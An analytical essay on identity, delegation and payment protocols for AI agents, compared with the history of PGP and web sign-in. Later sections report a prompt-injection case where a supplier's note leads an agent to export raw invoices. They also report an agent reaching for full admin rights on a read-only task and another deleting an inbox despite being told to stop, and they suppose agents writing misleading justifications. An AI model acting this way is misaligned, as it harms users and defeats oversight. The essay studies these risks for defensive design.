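In OAuth, the service holding the data checks tokens but doesn't sign anything. In this protocol, the booking agent signs its own description of the permission, including the fingerprint of the assistant's key. This prevents an attacker from tricking Alice into approving access to one site while she thinks she is approving another.

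A service doesn't have to use the whole procedure. AAuth has five modes, and a service can use different ones for different requests.

| Mode | What the service learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | which agent is calling | the agent's provider |
| Resource-managed | which person it acts for | the service's own login |
| Person identity | which person it acts for | the person server |
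| Person-server authorisation | the person and what she agreed to | the person server |
| Federated authorisation | the person and a policy decision | the service's own access server |

A weather site, for example, might need only the first mode, to recognise agents and limit how often each one calls. A bank would probably want the last mode, so that it can decide according to its own policy.

For the payment, the booking agent takes the agent role itself. It signs a request with its own key and sends it to Alice's person server, along with the token from her assistant as evidence that it is working for her. The person server checks whether the payment fits her instructions. If it does, the server helps the booking agent get a token for the payment company, which can't outlast the assistant's token.

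In AAuth, a new permission doesn't have to be a subset of the old one. Hardt gives the example of a flight-booking service that needs to charge a card through a payment processor, which neither the user nor her agent could do directly. Under SPKI's rule, a delegated permission contains only what both certificates allow, so combining "book a flight" with "charge a card" would permit nothing, and the travel site would need a separate certificate from the payment company. AAuth can allow the charge because the person server evaluates each step, but nobody can verify the result by calculation, as a supplier could with SPKI certificates.

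An agent can also create helpers, called sub-agents, each with its own key and a name that extends its parent's, such as planner.7f3c+search1. A helper can't request permission itself, so its parent does, and Alice doesn't have to approve each helper separately. A helper can't create helpers of its own. If Alice withdraws the parent's permission, the next request for a helper fails, though existing tokens may work for up to an hour.

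The person server can also keep a mission, a plain-language description of the task that Alice has approved, and compare every later request with it. Hardt chose plain language because earlier attempts at a shared vocabulary for permissions hadn't worked across many organisations. One of them, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, requires each program and service to agree in advance on the format of every kind of request. SPKI also left each application to define its own terms. A mission avoids this because only the person server has to interpret it, for example to judge whether a 10,000-dollar flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Alice can make that decision herself or leave it to a program, perhaps another AI agent.

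In Hardt's draft, the agent writes the justification that Alice reads before approving a request, and that justification may be misleading. The person server must therefore separate the agent's text from the service's own description, and must not rely on the agent's text alone when the service has described the same action. An agent could also propose a modest mission and expand it in small steps until it includes something Alice would have refused at the start. The draft recommends that the person server show her the whole accumulated mission each time, not just the latest change.

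The person server sees everything that Alice's agents request, which makes it valuable to attackers. She can run her own or move to another one. Outside the person server, the design protects her privacy better than ordinary logins do. It gives her a different pseudonym at every service, as CardSpace could, so companies can't match their records. If she works for a company, however, the tokens may also identify her employer, and that label is the same at every service. Hardt included it so that a service can block one company's misbehaving agents without blocking everyone else who uses the same person server.

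The pseudonym proves only that the travel site is dealing with the same customer as before. The person server may never have checked Alice's passport, and the draft tells services not to assume that it did.

Following IETF meetings in San Francisco in November 2026, Flanagan (2026) discusses the privacy of the people behind agents in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* Alongside the OAuth and WIMSE group meetings, the IETF held an exploratory session called AUDIT on tracing what agents do and who delegated it. A full trace helps a payment company settle a dispute, but it may also show a series of companies what a user bought and from whom. Hardt proposes giving the full record only to the user's person server, whereas OAuth token exchange passes a list of the services involved to each recipient.

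### Signed web requests and signed descriptions

Many agents visit websites as a person with a browser would. Sites want to admit useful agents and block scrapers, but a program can put any name in its request. Sacra's *Web Bot Auth as Infrastructure* explains that the security company Stytch first recognised agents by "fingerprinting", or comparing technical details of their traffic with those of known agents. This method can mistake other visitors for agents.

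With Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its website. The agent signs the name of the site it is visiting, with an expiry time, and the request includes the address where the site can find the key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way, and Cloudflare requires Web Bot Auth from any agent it lists as a "signed agent". Meunier (2025), *Web bot auth Glossary*, is a draft of shared terms for this work, started by a Cloudflare engineer. The same engineer has since written a specification with Hardt for finding and checking signing keys, and AAuth relies on it.

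Web Bot Auth lets the travel site verify that the request came from vendor.example's software. It doesn't identify the customer the software is acting for or show whether she agreed to buy anything. The site can block vendor.example if its agents misbehave, but it can't block one customer's agent unless it has another way to identify that agent.

The assistant may also need to identify the agent it is dealing with. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. Each agent has an "agent card", a file that lists its address, its skills and the login methods it accepts. The operator can sign the card. If the assistant gets the card directly from travel.example, the site's ordinary web certificate already shows where it came from, so the signature adds little. The signature is more useful when the assistant finds the card in a third-party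 directory, which might have changed the address. A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent has the skills on its card.

### Credentials for delegation and payment

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, is closer in design to SPKI. The identity-verification company Vouched gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, and Alice's permission is a signed verifiable credential that states what the agent may do. The travel site can check the credential even if it has never dealt with vendor.example.

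The KYA-OS specification has three levels, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). Level 1 uses existing logins and tokens, so that companies can start immediately. Level 2 adds decentralised identifiers, delegation through credentials, and revocation. Level 3 adds permanent audit records and closer management of agents over time. A travel site that knows only that an agent supports KYA-OS can't assume the agent has a signed permission, because delegation credentials start at level 2. The foundation reports early demonstrations in which agents bought goods for customers and the shop could check the agent, the buyer and the permission.

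Payments need stronger evidence, because a shop may lose the money if a customer denies having ordered something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses signed mandates. If Alice is present when the assistant finds a flight, the seller signs the exact order and price, and she signs the same order on her phone. If she will be away, she signs her conditions in advance, such as a flight to Lisbon bought before Friday for at most 400 dollars. The payment company can check her signature without trusting the assistant or the booking agent. As with SPKI's spending limits, a signature doesn't prevent somebody from using the mandate twice, so the payment company has to record which mandates it has paid.

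OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles purchases inside ChatGPT more simply. According to the software company Solenya, ChatGPT displays the checkout, while the shop remains the seller and handles the payment through its usual system. A payment company such as Stripe issues a token that delegates the payment. The shop doesn't need a signature from the customer's phone, but it has to trust that OpenAI and the payment company obtained the customer's consent.

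### How far they have got

None of the agent-specific drafts described here had become an IETF standard by December 2026. Hardt's AAuth was still an individual draft (version 11), and he listed its .NET, Python and Java implementations as "exploratory". According to Flanagan, it has nevertheless become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. AIMS also uses the foundation's Shared Signals standard, which lets one company alert another to a change, such as an account takeover, so that the second company can withdraw access early.

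NIST has begun with general guidance in a blog series on agent identity. The first post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared in August and argues that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

The most widely used protocols connect agents to tools and to one another. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that in December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main software development kits. In August 2026, veda.ng reported far higher download figures.

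| Protocol | Monthly downloads, JavaScript kit | Monthly downloads, Python kit |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 198,046,096 | 328,225,460 |
| A2A | 803 | 13,974,727 |

If the two MCP counts are comparable, downloads grew more than fivefold in eight months. But automated systems download the package again every time they test or rebuild a program, so the counts don't show how many people or companies use MCP. The 803 figure covers only one package name and may miss other JavaScript users of A2A.

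Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared protocols by downloads, code changes and GitHub stars (a rough measure of developers' interest) as of 19 November 2026. He found that the industry had largely settled on MCP for tools and A2A for communication, but that many approaches to identity and delegation were still competing. Web Bot Auth had the most downloads among the identity projects. Edwards had no obvious reason to favour it, since one of the two companies he runs, cheqd, works on decentralised identity. He also found that heavily publicised specifications were often not widely used.

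An analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers gives some idea of how agents log in to tools today. It found that 53% relied on fixed API keys and 8.5% used OAuth, according to IAMDevBox, a site for developers of login systems. The other 38.5% may use another method or none, so these figures don't show how many servers require a login. The analysis also counts every server equally, regardless of how much it is used. If the most popular servers use OAuth, it could protect a much larger share of requests than 8.5%.

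## Which of the old obstacles do AI agents face again?

Software can create, renew and replace an AI agent's keys, which removes the chores that most PGP users couldn't manage. Other obstacles remain, and some are worse, because an agent can act hundreds of times a day with somebody else's money or data.

| Obstacle | For agents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handling keys | much weaker | programs do it |
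| Understanding what one approves | stronger | many requests, and harm that builds up over several steps |
| Getting both ends to join | weaker for shops, as strong for sites that live on advertising | shops lose money to fraud, while publishers lose readers to agents |
| Rival standards | somewhat weaker | one company can update all its customers' agents |
| Names that don't show authority | stronger | the same agent can behave differently each time |
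| Revocation | weaker with one operator, stronger along a chain | each agent may hold its own pass |
| Privacy | stronger | requests reveal what a person wants |

### Keys are easy, approval is hard

Alice never sees her assistant's keys, so she can't choose the wrong one or email a private key to a friend. Agents also don't need digital wallets that are easy to use. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, reports that the payments company Block dropped its decentralised identity project, Web5, in late 2024 because it couldn't make the wallets easy enough to use.

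Alice still has to decide what her assistant may do, and many agents prompt her for approval before they act. She uses an assistant to save time, and answering each prompt takes up some of the time she saves.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents to write software, then surveyed 115 (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

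People are probably less careful than they say. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and once per session replaced an ordinary request with one to run a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

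Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have cared less because they weren't working on their own projects. But that can't easily explain why they got worse during a session, since the stakes didn't change.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting permissions in advance protects people better than deciding each time. The 113 participants, who had no software background, each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them outside what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action as it came up. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

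The standing rules gave less protection. People who used them let through 148 of 245 unwanted actions, or about 60%, compared with roughly 40% for people asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions themselves. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show exactly why the rules did worse.

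Better prompts help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

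The researchers showed such requests to 80 people, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| the exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
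| the same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two rows could be chance, since the interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests a day would take 55 minutes.

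Users of agents react to permission prompts much as PGP's users reacted to its extra steps. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned approval off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear.

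The best reply is that people don't have to approve each action an agent takes. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to think about a few larger decisions. But they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous. A signed limit of 400 dollars for a flight is better still, because the payment company can enforce it even if Alice reads the next prompt carelessly. Most other instructions, however, are harder to check than a price.

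### Who gains by checking a signature?

An agent can sign every request from its first day, but the signature has no effect until a service checks it. Delegation needs more preparation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that a bank must register a customer's public key before it can recognise a permission she has signed for her agent. For payments, the company running the agent can instead pay from its own account and charge her afterwards. This avoids the registration but makes the company another intermediary.

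Shops have a much better reason to check agents than Bob had to install PGP. Cloudflare argues in a position paper, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), that a site may see only the agent, so it bears the loss when a customer disputes an order or somebody uses a stolen password (summarised in Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). Cloudflare sells websites protection against bots, so it gains from this argument, but disputed orders do cost shops money.

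Visa and Mastercard have a similar interest. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, the scheme in which an agent signs its web requests. Agents register with the payment network, and companies such as Cloudflare check their signatures, so a small shop that already uses Cloudflare may have little to install. The card companies could presumably require these checks, as they once required encrypted connections.

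Sites funded by advertising are in a different position, because when Alice's assistant reads an article and summarises it for her, the publisher pays to serve the page and nobody sees the advertisements. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can now choose to block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements. If signatures help publishers turn agents away, publishers gain by checking them, but the agents' operators have a reason not to sign. DKIM gave senders a reason to sign, because signing helped their mail arrive.

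Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that some large operators identify themselves because reliable access is worth it, while others don't because they expect sites to block them. Sites can't simply refuse unsigned requests, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. Email recipients had the same difficulty with unsigned messages.

Sites can demand a signature only from visitors who behave like bots, for example by fetching a whole site in minutes. That catches crawlers, but probably not an assistant that opens one article. Sites have a growing reason to demand signatures, since more than half the traffic reaching Cloudflare's customers is now automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Signature checks will probably spread first in shopping, where both sides gain, and much more slowly among publishers.

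### Rival standards

Flanagan (2026) writes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that new groups working on AI standards seem to appear almost weekly. But she found less duplication between the World Wide Web Consortium and the IETF than one might expect, because groups with "AI" in their descriptions often work on different problems.

The split between PGP and S/MIME hurt adoption because each user had to choose one system or learn both. A company that runs agents can add a second format for all its customers in one update. Services have more work to do, because a bank that accepts three kinds of delegation may have to register its customers in three ways and decide which issuers to trust for each.

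Some new proposals return to old designs. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) would give agents certificates much as S/MIME gives them to people. A new format is unlikely to settle which authorities a bank should trust, the question that kept S/MIME inside organisations.

### A proven name doesn't predict behaviour

The SPKI group's argument against relying on names is stronger for agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the same instruction can lead an agent to take materially different actions on successive runs. A site can still track how much trouble a company's agents cause, as spam filters do with domains, but that record is a poor predictor of whether the next request will cause trouble.

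In the invoice example, perfect certificates for both the agent and the auditor would not have prevented the harm, because it came from how the agent had made the file.

An agent can also try to use more authority than its task needs. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it. Yan recounts a worse case. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no program outside the model enforced it.

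Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* proposes giving an agent a fresh identity for each mission, since nobody can predict how it will pursue a broad goal. This should limit the damage from any one mistake. But someone still has to turn each mission into a list of permissions, and if Alice does it, she gets more prompts.

An agent's identity is most useful for assigning blame after something goes wrong. Flanagan notes that if an agent exceeds Alice's budget, knowing who took part and what authority each had would help to decide who pays. SPKI's designers took a similar view of the record of who owned each key.

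In *People vs AI*, a March 2025 discussion on a cryptography mailing list, one participant said that a better web of trust is difficult to build because few people in technology have a clear model of "trust" or "identity", though everyone assumes they know what the words mean. The participant didn't think the interface was the reason.

### Withdrawing permission from a chain

An operator can stop its own AI agents far more easily than a PGP user could revoke a key. The operator knows where the agents run, they are normally online, and it can refuse to renew their credentials. Stopping agents that belong to several companies is harder.

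Suppose Alice's permission passes along a chain of $n$ agents, each with a token that lasts for a time $T$. She withdraws the permission just after the first agent gets its token. If no server checks with hers again, the first agent can obtain a token for the second just before its own runs out, the second can do the same for the third, and so on. The last token may then expire as late as

$$nT$$

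after she withdrew permission. With four agents and one-hour tokens, that is four hours. If no token can outlast the one it came from, which is the rule for payments in Hardt's AAuth, all four stop within one hour.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that credentials are hardest to revoke in decentralised systems. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it is no longer valid. PGP had the same weakness. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

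Workload identity systems can renew a software credential every hour without anyone noticing, which works for a company's own server. But if Alice asks an assistant in March to watch for cheap flights and a server keeps renewing the assistant's permission, by June the assistant may be relying on a request she has forgotten. If the server instead asks her again each week, it adds to the prompts that people already click through.

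### Following people through their agents

An agent's requests can reveal what someone wants and why, much as PGP's public signatures revealed who had met whom. Flanagan gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs all of this information, but several services can combine it if they can match the requests to one person.

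Sites have a legitimate reason to want such an identifier, since Web Bot Auth alone doesn't let them block one customer of a shared assistant. Rijo describes Cloudflare's response, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. How much such an identifier reduces privacy depends on whether each site receives a different one.

*Moving past bots vs. humans* describes a conflict between decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, of which systems have so far achieved only two at a time. For example, an open web that lets anyone in anonymously can't stop a blocked visitor from returning under a new account.

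Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, try to get closer to all three. Their draft works like this:

1. An agent's operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whatever its policy requires, such as that the operator is a registered company. The anchor signs an endorsement.
2. On a first visit, the agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement without showing it. (Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.)
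3. The proof includes a code tied to that site and the current period. The site can tell if someone uses the same endorsement twice in the period, but can't match it with visits elsewhere.
4. The site issues its own anonymous credential with a limit on use, and the agent presents it on later requests.

The site can limit how much each agent fetches, but it can't block a particular operator or audit its activity. If registration is easy, an operator can also collect several endorsements. Rescorla and Barnes accept these drawbacks because they want it to be hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots. The draft is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

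The method would suit an assistant that reads articles or compares prices. It would do less for one that buys a flight, since the airline has to know who is travelling. Companies that want evidence for disputes will ask for more identifying information, so the fraud that leads them to adopt these systems also makes the systems less private.

### Two lessons from web sign-in

People who have studied the earlier failures draw opposite conclusions. Some would build on companies that already have the customers. In a Cloudflare press release (2025), Visa's Jack Forestell said merchants shouldn't have to choose between blocking bots and serving real customers, and Mastercard's Jorn Lambert said working with Cloudflare would make it simpler for merchants to check agents. Facebook's sign-in is the obvious precedent, since it succeeded where open systems had not.

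Others see that success as the mistake to avoid. A paper published by the American Arbitration Association, which runs a large system for settling disputes out of court, compares the two periods. It calls public-key infrastructure "the right fix" because it used cryptography to tie a person's identity to their consent, but considers it too complex for everyday use. Electronic signature services such as Docusign replaced it, acting as witness, notary and record keeper. The paper argues that this arrangement breaks down without the intermediary.

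The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects to Web Bot Auth because sites that can identify every bot can block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid, and admit only an approved list. EFF argues that researchers, archivists and start-ups would then lose access. Tech Policy Press published a similar warning in July 2025 about Cloudflare, a single company whose list of blocked AI crawlers affects much of the web. Agent Community, which favours independent agents, worries that newcomers will start at a disadvantage if one network uses its registry to decide which agents count as good.

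Cloudflare answers in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that anyone can implement the standards it uses and that it is "one option, not the whole stack". It has also proposed a registry format that lets anyone publish lists of agents' keys for sites to choose from. These concessions matter, but sites still decide whose agents to let in, even if anyone can write software that uses an open format. OpenID Connect is an open standard too, and most consumer sites still show only a few sign-in buttons.

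Mozilla, whose Persona system lost this contest, is helping to design an alternative called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). PACT is mainly for people and uses anonymous endorsements much like those of Rescorla and Barnes. Mozilla (2026) suggests that many kinds of organisation could act as anchors, including email services and VPN providers. An agent could carry its user's credentials, or its operator could vouch for it.

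Mozilla opposes schemes that rely on proof from the device, such as Apple's, because access to the web would depend on buying hardware from a few manufacturers. It admits that PACT could also concentrate power if one service managed access for many sites. To limit this risk, each site chooses its own service, and each service chooses which anchors to trust. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and browser makers support PACT, and highlights Cloudflare's phrase about trust "on Cloudflare's network".

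Web certificates offer a possible middle course. Rescorla and Barnes compare their anchors to certificate authorities, a small number of which serve millions of sites under common rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt. No single organisation has the standing or the money to build one, so the work might best go to a standards body with government funding, but no standards body has taken it on.

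A free issuer would solve only part of the problem. Any small developer with a domain can already publish a key and prove that an agent comes from that domain, but this gives a shop no reason to admit the agent. *AIP* makes the same point about decentralised identifiers. Let's Encrypt didn't have to show visitors that a site's owner was trustworthy, because browsers accept any site that proves control of its domain.

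### Where the comparison with PGP breaks down

Agents can change much faster than mail programs could. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would become Claude Code's default on most subscriptions, and it began the change a week later. To fix the Efail flaws, by contrast, millions of people had to update separate mail programs. But the services an agent connects to, such as a bank's servers, will not change that quickly just because the agent has.

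A few companies also run many of the agents that ordinary people use. Cloudflare's paper names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples. Either company could give keys to all its customers at once, as WhatsApp did, without the customers having to decide anything. That would weaken the network effect considerably, since a shop that can check a handful of operators could recognise most of its customers' agents.

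Programs such as OpenClaw, which run on a person's own computer, have no operator to vouch for them, and their users may have to manage keys and permissions themselves. These users are the closest equivalent to PGP users, and a system built around large operators would serve them worst.

The other difference is that disputed orders give shops, banks and card companies a financial reason to pay for verification, which no one had with private email. But these companies want to settle who bears the loss, and a system that does this well could still leave Alice with little control over what her agent does or who can watch it.
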